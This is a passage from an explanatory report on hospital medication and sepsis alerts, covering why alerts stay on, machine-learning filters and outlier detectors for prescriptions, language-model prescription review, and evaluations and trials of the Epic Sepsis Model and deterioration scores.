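| Tailored intensive care alerts | Some hidden in five units, new alerts in four | – | 12% fewer high-risk combinations and more monitoring |
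| Passive COVID-19 prompt | 82% fewer | – | More precautions ordered |
| Redesigned beta-blocker alert | More than with the commercial version | Higher | More prescriptions |
| Alerts sent to pharmacists | – | Higher | – |

None of these results measures injuries. The Dutch trial comes closest because its panel had selected drug combinations that doctors should avoid or use with special care. But most patients who receive such a combination are not harmed, so a 12% fall in combinations may not mean a 12% fall in injuries. The fall in injuries could be smaller if doctors mainly stopped prescribing the combinations that were easiest to replace.

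### Why hospitals leave alerts on

Many hospitals keep alerts that clinicians almost always override. Hussain and colleagues note that safety concerns and pressure from patient safety groups, such as the Leapfrog Group, make alerts hard to turn off. A hospital that removes a warning could lose credit for that warning in Leapfrog's test.

Fear of liability also discourages hospitals from turning off alerts. If a hospital turns off a warning and the drug combination later injures a patient, a lawyer can point to the decision and the people who made it. Keeping the alert on gives the hospital a record that it warned the doctor and she went ahead. An extra alert therefore seems to protect the hospital, even if it makes the doctor less likely to notice the next one.

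Vendor defaults also make it easier for hospitals to keep alerts than to remove them. A commercial database like the one the Brigham adopted comes with thousands of warnings, and the hospital has to justify only the warnings it removes.

An alert may also have no one responsible for it. The Rochester team introduced its COVID-19 alert in an emergency, with no plan to review or retire it, and it kept firing after protective equipment was plentiful and the special COVID-19 units had closed. When the informatics team proposed retiring it, infection prevention staff worried that doctors would order fewer precautions. The later drop to 14% showed that their concern was reasonable. The teams made progress by agreeing to track precautions as well as alerts.

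The reply to these arguments is that an unread warning doesn't protect anyone, and can do harm if clinicians learn to dismiss the warnings beside it. The legal protection is doubtful too, because a log showing years of near-universal overrides could also be evidence that the hospital knew its alerts weren't working and did nothing. A written review of why the hospital retired an alert and what it checked afterward may be easier to defend.

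Clinicians may still read an alert that they usually override. At Vanderbilt, they accepted 1.5% of 488,425 weekly alerts, or about 7,300. Only some of those clinicians would have done the same thing without a prompt. Before retiring an alert permanently, a hospital could hide it from a randomly chosen half of its clinicians for a few months and compare what the two groups order. For a common reminder, this would show fairly quickly whether the alert changes care. A rare and dangerous drug combination would produce too few cases, so the hospital would have to rely on chart reviews and the judgment of a panel like the Dutch one.

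## Machine learning that predicts overrides or flags unusual prescriptions

Reviewing alerts by hand, as Vanderbilt did, can take a hospital hours per alert. Researchers have also tried machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past records. Some models predict which alerts clinicians will override, so that the order entry system can hide them. Others flag prescriptions that are unusual for the kind of patient receiving them, whether or not an alert rule covers them.

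*The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) found ten hospital studies of these models up to May 2023. Only two of the models had gone into daily use, and none of the research teams had validated its model on data from another hospital.

### How a filter learns from past clicks

Researchers build an override filter by training a model on a log of past alerts. The inputs are facts known when each alert appeared, such as the drug, the patient's age and the clinician's department. The label is the clinician's response, accept or override. The model learns which combinations of inputs go with each response, then estimates the probability that a clinician will accept each new alert. The hospital chooses a threshold, and the software hides alerts whose probability falls below it. A higher threshold hides more alerts, including more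 that clinicians would have accepted.

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue*, built such filters from 6,453 prescriptions at a Taiwanese teaching hospital. The alerts flagged mismatches between drugs and diagnoses. The inputs were the patient's age and sex, the diagnosis, the drug, the department and the physician's identity. The best of five models, a neural network, had an AUC of 0.94, meaning that it ranked a randomly chosen accepted alert above a randomly chosen overridden one about 94% of the time.

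In the paper's results table, the columns for sensitivity and positive predictive value seem to be swapped, as do those for specificity and negative predictive value. As printed, the results for the five models imply different acceptance rates for the same test data. With the columns exchanged, they all imply that physicians accepted about 57% of the alerts. This matters because Graafsma and colleagues report positive predictive values of 9% to 100% across the field, and the 100% comes from one of these five models. That model predicted acceptance for almost every alert and was right about 57% of the time.

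Graafsma and colleagues also describe a 2022 study by Liu and colleagues of nearly 3.5 million alerts from a US university medical center. Liu's team set each model's threshold to keep at least 99% of accepted alerts, then compared how many alerts the models could hide. The weakest model hid 14%, and the best, which used gradient boosting (a method that combines many small decision trees), hid 54%.

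The table gives results for three filters. The Taiwan figures use the corrected columns and assume that a positive prediction means acceptance, as the paper's discussion suggests.

| | Neural network, Taiwan | Gradient boosting, Taiwan | Gradient boosting, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts that clinicians accepted | 57% | 57% | About 9% |
| Alerts hidden | 42% | 32% | 54% |
| Accepted alerts lost | 12% | 5% | Up to 1% |
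| Acceptance rate of the remaining alerts | 87% | 79% | 19% |

The US filter looks the safest, but applied to the whole log, it would still have hidden about 3,000 alerts that clinicians had accepted, out of about 1.9 million hidden in total. All three results come from past records, so they don't show how clinicians would respond to the remaining alerts.

### Why an override is a poor label

A filter of this kind treats each override as proof that the alert was not worth showing. In the earlier example of 1,040 alerts, clinicians overrode all 995 false ones and 9 of the 45 true ones. The table compares a filter that correctly predicts whether clinicians will override each alert with one that correctly identifies every true alert.

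| | Predicts clicks perfectly | Identifies true alerts perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts hidden | 1,004 | 995 |
| Accepted alerts lost | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| True alerts hidden | 9 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| Accuracy when scored against clicks | 100% | 99.1% |

Scored against clicks, the safer filter looks slightly worse, because it shows nine warnings that clinicians dismissed.

Hiding those nine warnings could do harm even though clinicians had ignored them, because with 995 false alerts gone, clinicians might have paid enough attention to catch some of the nine. The hospital also stops collecting responses to the alerts it hides, so retraining the filter on new responses can't correct the mistake. If clinicians had become less careful before the training data ended and had overridden 18 true alerts, the filter would have hidden all 18.

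Mistaken overrides can also cluster in one type of alert, as they did with kidney alerts in Karen Nanji's outpatient study. A filter trained on that log would probably hide many of those alerts, even though clinicians were usually wrong to override them. A filter that uses the physician's identity, as the Taiwanese one did, would similarly show the fewest warnings to the doctors who dismiss the most, even if those doctors are careless.

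Accepted alerts aren't reliable labels either. Park and colleagues found that doctors in Seoul often re-entered the same prescription after appearing to accept an alert. A filter trained on the raw log would keep showing many alerts that hadn't changed the prescription.

Researchers sometimes assume that override rates are close to false alert rates when they compare systems. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) reports that 25% of its weakest alerts and 66% of its strongest were true. It compares these figures favorably with drug alerts by making this assumption about published override rates of 49 to 96%. Chart reviews don't support the assumption for every type of alert.

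*Learning from Disagreement* (2026), a preprint, proposes using overrides to train clinical AI on what clinicians prefer. It concerns long-term illnesses such as heart failure, where similar recommendations recur and results appear over weeks or months. Developers could therefore check how patients fared after an override, although many other factors could explain the outcome. A single drug order in a hospital usually provides much less evidence.

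### Better labels, protected alerts and silent trials

The most direct remedy is to train the filter on expert judgments instead of clicks. *Machine learning for medication error detection* (2026), a scoping review, lists a model that used 3,047 expert-checked samples. The model found 80% of the cases experts had marked, and its published scores imply that about 64% of its flags were right. Such labels take a lot of work to collect when true alerts are rare. At the rate in the worked example, reviewers would have to read about 10,400 charts to find 450 true alerts.

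Pharmacists' interventions are easier to collect as a label because hospitals already record them. Balestra and colleagues (2021), as described in Graafsma and colleagues' review, used 181,407 orders from a US medical center to predict which ones needed a pharmacist to intervene. The model caught 99% of these orders, but only 9% of the orders it flagged needed an intervention. These figures imply that pharmacists would still have to check about 65% of all orders. The label also leaves out any errors the pharmacists missed.

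For some alerts, information in the patient's chart is a better label than whether the clinician overrode the alert. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) uses records showing that a patient has tolerated the drug, which is a common reason for overriding allergy alerts.

A hospital can also keep a list of protected alerts that the filter may never hide. The most severe drug interactions are obvious candidates, since clinicians are rarely right to override those alerts. Suppose the list in the worked example covers six of the nine wrongly overridden alerts and 50 false ones. Clinicians would then see 92 alerts instead of 36, still far fewer than 1,040. The other three wrongly overridden alerts would stay hidden, because the list covers only mistakes that someone has foreseen.

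Poly and colleagues suggest a softer approach, in which the software either shows unwanted alerts passively or leaves them out and emails each physician a weekly report. A passive alert could still prevent an error, but the email might arrive after the patient has taken the drug.

Before using a filter, a hospital can test it silently. The software marks the alerts it would hide, but clinicians still see all of them, and reviewers check a sample of the marked alerts. The sample has to be large or well chosen, because a random 300 of the 1,004 alerts in the example would contain fewer than three of the nine true ones on average, and about 4% of such samples would contain none. Reviewers would find more true alerts by concentrating on dangerous drugs and on alert types with many unjustified overrides. After launch, the hospital could keep showing a small random share of the alerts the filter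 would otherwise hide, to see whether clinicians had begun to act on them.

### Flagging a prescription without a rule

Suppose a doctor clicks the wrong name in a menu and orders a diabetes drug for a patient who doesn't have diabetes. The dose is normal, the patient isn't allergic to the drug, and it doesn't interact with anything else the patient takes. No alert appears unless someone has written a rule for that drug and diagnosis.

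Outlier detection can catch this error by comparing the order with past prescribing. Leviatan, Oberman and colleagues (2020), in *Associations of physicians’ prescribing experience, work hours, and workload with prescription errors*, describe how the commercial system MedAware does this. For each drug, the software builds a model of the patients who usually receive it and of the circumstances in which doctors prescribe it. It then flags an order that is very unlikely for the patient:

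Flag the order if P(order | patient's record) < threshold

The left side is the probability of that order given the record. With a lower threshold, the system produces fewer alerts but misses more errors. MedAware checks for drugs that don't fit the patient, drugs that conflict with laboratory results, unusual doses and duplicate treatment.

Flagging unusual prescriptions doesn't require a record of overrides, but it depends on past prescribing being mostly sound. It will miss mistakes that many doctors make, such as adding an anti-inflammatory painkiller to warfarin, because they are too common to stand out. It may also flag the right drug for a patient with a rare disease.

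*Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* (2021) criticizes an earlier method for using only the dose and the daily frequency. A method that ignores the patient's age and weight can fail to flag an adult dose ordered for a small child.

Checking one order at a time may also miss the context of a patient's other drugs. Hogue and colleagues (2021), whose study is also in Graafsma and colleagues' review, tested an outlier model at a Canadian hospital for mothers and children. The model identified 26% of atypical orders but 75% of atypical drug profiles, which combine a patient's drugs.

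### Three evaluations of MedAware

Schiff, Volk and colleagues (2017), in *Screening for medication errors using an outlier detection system*, ran MedAware on records from 2009 to 2013 for 747,985 patients at two Boston medical centers. *Using a Machine Learning System to Identify and Prevent Medication Prescribing Errors* (Rozenblum et al., 2020) drew on outpatient records from two Boston centers for the same years. The two studies probably share much of their data, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

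The only live test of the three was a 2019 study by Segal and colleagues at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. The hospital ran the system silently for several months, then let doctors in one internal medicine department see the alerts.

| | Boston, 2017 | Sheba, 2019 | Boston, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of test | Past records | Live use | Past records |
| Alerts | 15,693 | 282 from 78,017 orders | 10,668 |
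| Judged valid or relevant | 76% | 85% | 79.7% |
| Led to a changed order | – | 43 to 48% | – |

The 76% in the first column is 96 of 126 reviewed alerts, 54 of which reviewers considered highly valuable. In the 2020 study, the existing software would not have produced 68.2% of MedAware's alerts. The range for changed orders at Sheba comes from two accounts of the same study. Graafsma and colleagues give 43%, while *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* reports that doctors stopped or changed 135 prescriptions after 282 alerts, which is 48%.

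*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) describes MedAware as producing close to 100 times fewer alerts than Sheba's older software and over eight times as many prescribing changes. The second claim is wrong because the eightfold difference is in the share of alerts after which doctors changed an order (43% for MedAware and 5.3% for the older system), not in the number of changes. Per 1,000 prescriptions, the older system flagged 371 and led to roughly 20 changes, if each flagged prescription had one alert. MedAware produced about four alerts and two changes.

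Many of those 20 changes may have been unnecessary, since reviewers judged only 16% of the older system's alerts clinically relevant. The comparison is also indirect. The older system's figures match those in *Prescriber response to computerized drug alerts*, which used 2013 data from 18 departments, while the MedAware trial took place in one department from 2016 to 2018. Still, the counts suggest that MedAware works better when used alongside ordinary alerts, as Sheba did, than as a replacement for them.

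Reviewing flagged orders can't show how many errors a system misses. In a study by Leviatan and colleagues, MedAware flagged 0.23% of 1.65 million orders at Sheba, while earlier studies had found errors in 2 to 14% of prescriptions. Even if the true error rate was only 2% and every flag was right, the system would have caught about one error in nine. Leviatan and colleagues acknowledge that the flags probably understate the number of errors.

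They still used the flags as a stand-in for errors. The system flagged 0.37% of doctors' first five prescriptions for a drug, compared with 0.13% of prescriptions after they had prescribed it more than 40 times. Inexperience could explain the difference, but a doctor who seldom uses a drug may also be treating an unusual patient, and the system is designed to flag unusual patients.

MedAware partly funded Leviatan and colleagues' study but had no part in designing or funding the 2020 Boston study, according to MedCity News (2019). The Boston study estimated that the alerts might have saved more than $60 each in the costs of injuries, but the doctors there never saw them. The Sheba results cover changed orders, not injuries.

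Two other systems have been used in practice. At a Korean university hospital, Lee and colleagues (2022) combined a neural network with existing rules for children's outpatient prescriptions. Graafsma and colleagues report that alerts fell from 1,613 to 158 a month. In testing, the system caught 81% of prescription errors, and 73% of its alerts were correct.

*Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) reports on MedGuard, a Taiwanese system that warns when nothing in the patient's record seems to justify a drug. Its developers derived the usual pairings of drugs and diagnoses from 1.3 billion insurance prescriptions. In live use, it issued alerts for 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, and doctors accepted 56.55% of the alerts. The alerts also recommend diagnoses, so some doctors may have accepted an alert by adding a missing diagnosis, which improves the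 record but doesn't change the treatment. The study had no comparison group.

### Models that suggest changes to alert rules

A hospital can use a model to propose changes to its alerts for people to review, rather than to hide alerts. Liu, McCoy and colleagues did this in *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* (2024), using nearly 3 million alerts at Vanderbilt, of which clinicians had accepted 12.3%. Their model predicted clinicians' responses with an AUC of 0.919. They then turned the patterns behind its predictions into 1,727 readable suggestions. One pattern was that clinicians were less likely to accept a breast cancer screening alert for a patient in hospice care.

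This model also learned from clicks, but a reviewer can judge whether excluding hospice patients from an alert makes medical sense. Of the model's suggestions, 76 matched changes that Vanderbilt staff later made by hand, and interviews with clinicians supported another 20. These 96 would have removed 9.3% of the alerts, according to VUMC's *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024). VUMC also says they would have maintained patient safety, but a calculation from old logs can't establish that. The other 94% of the suggestions had no such support, so reviewers would have to sort through many to find the useful ones.

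Language models can also suggest changes to alerts. In *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* (2023), five clinicians rated 36 suggestions from ChatGPT and 29 from people for improving seven alerts. The 20 highest-rated suggestions included nine from ChatGPT (25% of its suggestions) and 11 from people (38% of theirs). The reviewers found ChatGPT's suggestions relevant and easy to understand but showed little willingness to accept them. Newer models may do better than the one in this early study.

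*Why do users override alerts?* (2024) applies a language model to the comments that clinicians leave when they override an alert. Summaries of these comments could save much of the reading that made the work in *Cranky comments* slow. A hospital would still need to check the alert's rule against patients' charts, because a comment may be wrong and a summary may omit the comment that identifies the fault.

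### Language models that screen prescriptions

A language model can also check a prescription directly, using notes as well as coded data. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (2025) tested this on 40 invented cases, containing 91 errors, across 16 specialties. The researchers built five versions that looked up reference material before answering, then compared the best one with a pharmacist working alone and with a pharmacist using the model.

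The pharmacist with the model did best, finding 61% of the errors, and 57% of the flagged problems were real. For errors that could cause serious harm, accuracy was 1.5 times that of the pharmacist alone.

Pharmacists in China must approve every prescription before it is dispensed, so a model could save them a lot of work. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* puts the daily workload at hundreds to thousands of prescriptions. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* examines models that run on a hospital's own computers to support pharmacists rather than replace them.

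Invented cases make any such tool look more precise than it would be in daily work because they contain so many errors. The 40 cases here had more than two errors each. Suppose a pharmacist reviews 1,000 real prescriptions, five of them dangerous, with a model that catches 61% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The model would flag about 53 prescriptions, of which only three would be dangerous.

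## Sepsis and deterioration alerts in working hospitals

Most of the machine learning models in the last section have run only on past records. Hospitals have used risk scores for sepsis and deterioration on wards for years, so researchers can check whether the alerts change treatment and whether more patients survive.

### From a score to an alert

The Epic Sepsis Model, which comes with the Epic record system, is one of the most widely used sepsis scores in US hospitals. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra et al., 2024) describes how the model's first version worked at the University of Michigan. Every 20 minutes, the software used the patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. Epic suggested an alert threshold between 5 and 8, and a hospital committee chose 6.

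One score at or above the threshold is enough to trigger an alert, and a patient who stays five days receives 360 scores, so a long stay gives many chances for a false alarm. The hospital also has to decide whether every later high score should trigger another alert or whether to suppress alerts for some hours after the first.

The Epic Deterioration Index works in a similar way but predicts a broader set of emergencies. Every 15 minutes, it combines 31 measures to estimate the risk that a patient will die, have a cardiac arrest, move to intensive care or need the rapid response team (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024, *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*). This team of specialists comes to patients who are deteriorating on ordinary wards.

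### Why the right response is often unclear

No single test shows quickly whether a patient has sepsis. Suppose an alert fires for a woman with a fever, a fast pulse and a high white cell count the day after surgery. She may have an infection, or her body may be reacting to the operation. Her doctor could start antibiotics, order blood tests, examine her again in two hours or do nothing. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (Hijjawi and Ssentongo, 2026) cites an estimate that sepsis mortality rises by about 8% with each hour of delay. But antibiotics have side effects and encourage resistant bacteria, so treating every flagged patient would do harm too.

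Researchers can't easily tell afterwards whether an alert was correct, because their definitions of sepsis depend partly on what clinicians did. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, counted a patient as septic if organ function worsened around the time that staff took a culture and started antibiotics. (Andrew Wong led this study, and Adrian Wong led the Boston intensive care studies described earlier.) A correct alert therefore counts as a false alarm if a doctor dismisses it and nobody ever treats the infection. An alert may also count as a success if it prompts a doctor to treat a patient whose organs are failing for another reason.

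Dutta, McMurry and Tasi (2026) found that the measured accuracy and lead time of a locally trained sepsis model varied considerably with the definition of sepsis they used.

Timing makes dismissals even harder to judge. A doctor may examine a patient, find no infection and close the alert, and the patient may develop sepsis three days later. The alert counts as correct when judged over the whole hospital stay, even though the patient didn't have sepsis when the doctor closed it and closing it may have been the right response.

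### Scores that repeat what clinicians already suspect

A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, a lactate test or antibiotics. If a sepsis model uses such orders as inputs, its score rises after the doctor has acted. The score then predicts sepsis well, but the alert comes when she already suspects it, a problem researchers call label leakage.

Kamran and colleagues measured it in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, called AUC in earlier sections), which here is the probability that a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. They calculated the AUROC three times, each time using fewer of the model's scores.

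| Scores included | AUROC | Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The first row shows how a vendor or hospital could make the model look excellent by including scores from patients who were already septic. In the last row, which matters most to a doctor who has not yet thought of sepsis, the model did no better than chance. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered fluids, antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria.

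Leakage may not explain the whole drop. Any model has fewer results to use early in a stay. The method may also have pushed the AUROC below 0.5. Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score, counting scores until discharge for patients without sepsis but only until the first order indicating suspected sepsis for patients with it. Patients without sepsis could therefore have more scores, which made a high maximum more likely.

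### The Epic Sepsis Model from 2021 to 2026

Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone outside Epic had published a validation. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. It had an AUROC of 0.63, a sensitivity of 33% and a PPV of 12%, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

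These figures fit the PPV formula from the earlier worked example. With sepsis in 6.6% of stays and a false-positive rate of 17%, the model flags 18% of patients, and about one in eight of those flagged has sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that staff would need to evaluate eight people to find one case even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that staff would need to make 109 evaluations per case if they re-examined patients at every high score to find sepsis occurring within the next four hours.

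The model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, but clinicians gave 60% of those patients timely antibiotics. The alert could help only when it fired for a patient whose sepsis clinicians had missed, which happened with 7% of patients with sepsis. In Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that the model is meant to find such hard-to-recognize patients and that each health system has to choose thresholds that suit its users.

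Later studies showed that Michigan's result was not unusual. Patel and colleagues pooled three studies of the first version, covering 922,754 hospital stays, and found an AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). In one of them, it ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Patients in these hospitals probably needed it most.

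Epic told TechTarget that the meta-analysis consisted largely of studies of its first-generation models (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*). The objection is fair for sepsis, because Epic released a second version of that model in 2022. The new version uses gradient boosting and lets each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 organizations still used the first version.

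Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the second version at four US health systems, using scores the software calculated live during 227,091 patient visits. To compare the sites fairly, they set each site's threshold so that the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
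| Threshold needed to flag 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV over the hospital stay | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| High scores to check per case in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The second version was better than the first at every site and every threshold. On the same patients, the first version had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs from 7% to 14%. The second version also depended less on clinicians already suspecting sepsis. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUROC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

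A higher AUROC did not solve the problem of false alarms. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. The researchers calculated that silencing the software for eight hours after each alert would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but the PPV would stay low. They recommend bedside screening by nurses or short team meetings to separate true alerts from false ones.

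The thresholds in the table show why a hospital can't copy another hospital's settings. A threshold of 14 flagged 60% of cases at Michigan, but Emory needed a threshold of 37 to flag the same share. Michigan staff also had no usable score for many of the sickest arrivals. The model is unreliable in a patient's first hour until a blood count is available, so the accuracy figures exclude patients who became septic in that time. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

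### The claim that staff acknowledged 13% of alerts

Mirugwe wrote in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (October 2026) that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts in 2023. The article cites *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024). That paper compares six deterioration scores at Yale New Haven Health, but the sepsis model isn't one of them, and the main text gives no acknowledgement rate.

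The figure seems to come from a 2024 webinar. Jennifer Johnson, a nurse practitioner at Yale New Haven Health and a co-author of the Edelson paper, said that the sepsis model had fired more than 140,000 times in the first ten months of 2023 and that staff had acknowledged 13% of the alerts. AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* (2024) records the claim. AgileMD sells eCART, the score that Yale chose instead, and Edelson co-founded the company.

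The number may well be right, since Johnson worked at the hospital system and had reason to know. But the recap omits what counted as acknowledging an alert, whether the 140,000 included repeated alerts for the same patient, and how often staff examined a patient without clicking on the alert. The number is therefore weak evidence that staff ignored patients, and it is not a peer-reviewed override rate.

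Mirugwe also misreports Kamran and colleagues' results, saying that the model identified high-risk patients in "87% of cases". That figure comes from the model's AUROC, which was 0.87. The model flagged 79% of sepsis cases.

### Randomized trials

MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland, tested the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model in its emergency department from August to December 2019. The trial included 598 patients, according to Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. Staff saw alerts for 285 of them. For the other 313, the software recorded the alerts without showing them.

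| | Alerts shown | Alerts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from arrival to antibiotics | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours |
| Median days alive and out of hospital, of the next 28 | 24.1 | 22.5 |

So a model that ranked patients poorly in Michigan still sped up treatment in Cleveland. Yasir Tarabichi, who led the trial, argued that a validation study measures how well the model performs, while a trial tests whether physicians do better with it. The setting probably helped too, since MetroHealth had the lowest sepsis rate of the four systems in the 2026 study, and the first version worked better in hospitals with low rates. Pharmacists also saw the alerts, which may have shortened the wait for the drug. The trial was too small to show whether the alerts saved lives.

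The SCREEN trial, which Arabi and colleagues published in 2024, was large enough to study deaths, with about 60,000 patients on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. It used the stepped-wedge design described earlier, in which wards switch to the alerts in random order. The alert used a fixed rule instead of machine learning, and fired when a patient had at least two of low blood pressure, fast breathing and an altered mental state. After adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alerts (95% confidence interval 7 to 23%). Staff ordered more lactate tests and gave more fluids after alerts. The alert periods also had more *Clostridioides difficile* infections, a complication of antibiotics, so the extra treatment may have harmed some patients.

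The trial overlapped with the pandemic, which changed the patients and the wards during the alert rollout. The researchers adjusted for this, but in a stepped-wedge trial the periods with alerts come later on average than the periods without them, so the result depends more on adjustment than in a parallel-group trial.

CONCERN, a deterioration score, deliberately uses leakage, in which a model's inputs reflect what clinicians already suspect. Nurses who are worried about a patient check on her more often and write more notes, even before her vital signs change. The software detects these patterns and alerts the rest of the team, including doctors who may not yet share the nurse's suspicion. Rossetti and colleagues reported a randomized trial of the score in 2025, covering 74 hospital units and about 60,000 hospital stays. In units with the score, the risk of death was 35.6% lower and patients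 went home sooner. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about 25%, which may have helped some patients survive.

A reduction of more than a third is very large for a display that clinicians can ignore. Randomizing 74 units gives less protection against chance imbalances than randomizing 60,000 patients, so another trial should confirm the size of the effect.

By contrast, a trial of kidney-injury alerts found no overall benefit. Laboratory results reveal acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Wilson and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 6,030 patients at six hospitals to two groups, and doctors saw a pop-up alert for patients in only one of them. Within two weeks, 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% in the other group had died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury. At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients died with the alerts and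 8.6% without them.

The researchers could not explain the extra deaths. Only 765 of the patients were at those two hospitals, so chance could have exaggerated the difference, but a hospital can't assume that an accurate alert is harmless. The alert may have prompted doctors to give fluids to patients who didn't need them or to stop drugs that patients did need. Kidney injury also has no standard treatment like antibiotics for sepsis, so a doctor who reads the alert may not know what to do.

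### Why comparing answered with unanswered alerts misleads

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis alert from Johns Hopkins, monitored about 590,000 patient visits. In their review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, Hadweh, Niset and colleagues (2025) report that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. They call this prospective evidence that an alert can improve outcomes, and Mirugwe describes the study as a trial, although it did not randomize which alerts clinicians acted on.

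Clinicians may answer alerts fastest when sepsis is obvious. Suppose 1,000 patients with sepsis trigger alerts. Half have typical symptoms and a 10% risk of death, and the other half have confusing symptoms and a 20% risk. Clinicians promptly answer 80% of the alerts for typical patients and 40% for the rest. Suppose also that answering an alert does not affect survival.

| | Answered within three hours | Not answered in time |
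|---|---|---|
| Typical patients | 400, of whom 40 die | 100, of whom 10 die |
| Patients with confusing symptoms | 200, of whom 40 die | 300, of whom 60 die |
| Mortality | 13.3% | 17.5% |

Mortality is 4.2 percentage points lower after a prompt answer to an alert, even though the answers had no effect on mortality. Researchers can adjust for age, vital signs and other recorded differences, but the record may not include how confusing the patient looked to the doctor. Nurses on well-staffed wards may also answer alerts faster and give better care in other ways.

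The bias can run in the opposite direction. If clinicians respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death, prompt responses will be associated with more deaths. Researchers therefore can't tell whether an alert helps or harms patients by comparing answered and unanswered alerts, unless they know why some went unanswered.

Comparing all eligible patients before and after the alerts arrive avoids this problem because it doesn't sort patients by their clinicians' behavior, but other things also change over time. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes such a comparison in two children's emergency departments, where nurses received an interruptive alert and called a short team meeting. The average time to antibiotics fell from 112 to 102 minutes. Mortality among children with sepsis fell from 6.1% (45 of 741)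 to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), a difference that chance could explain.

Gallo and colleagues used regression discontinuity, a better way to study an alert without a trial. At Stanford Hospital, when a patient's deterioration score reached 65, the patient's nurse and doctor received an alert asking them to meet and go through a checklist. The study compared patients just below and just above that threshold. A patient whose highest score was 64 is probably much like one who reached 66, but only the second triggered the alert, so the comparison comes close to random assignment.

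At the threshold score of 65, the alert reduced the share of patients who had a rapid response call, a cardiac arrest or a transfer to intensive care by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). The estimated effect on deaths was close to zero, but the interval was wide (6.4 percentage points lower to 5.6 higher). The main result was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included patients whose scores were more than nine points from the threshold.

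Fewer transfers don't always mean that patients did better. In the CONCERN trial, transfers rose and deaths fell. At Stanford, the meeting may have prevented some emergencies, or it may have replaced rapid response calls that staff would otherwise have made. The interval for the effect on deaths is too wide to tell which.

### Automatic calls to the rapid response team

RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey had its software notify the rapid response team directly when a patient's Epic Deterioration Index was high. A study of the change covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. In-hospital mortality among patients with scores above 60 fell from 23.1% to 18.6% afterward, according to Pennic (2026), *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, and Perry (2026), *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*.

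The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw data, but by 18% after the researchers adjusted for risk. About a quarter of the apparent benefit therefore came from differences between the patients before and after the change. An 18% reduction in the odds would lower mortality from the original 23.1% to about 19.8%.

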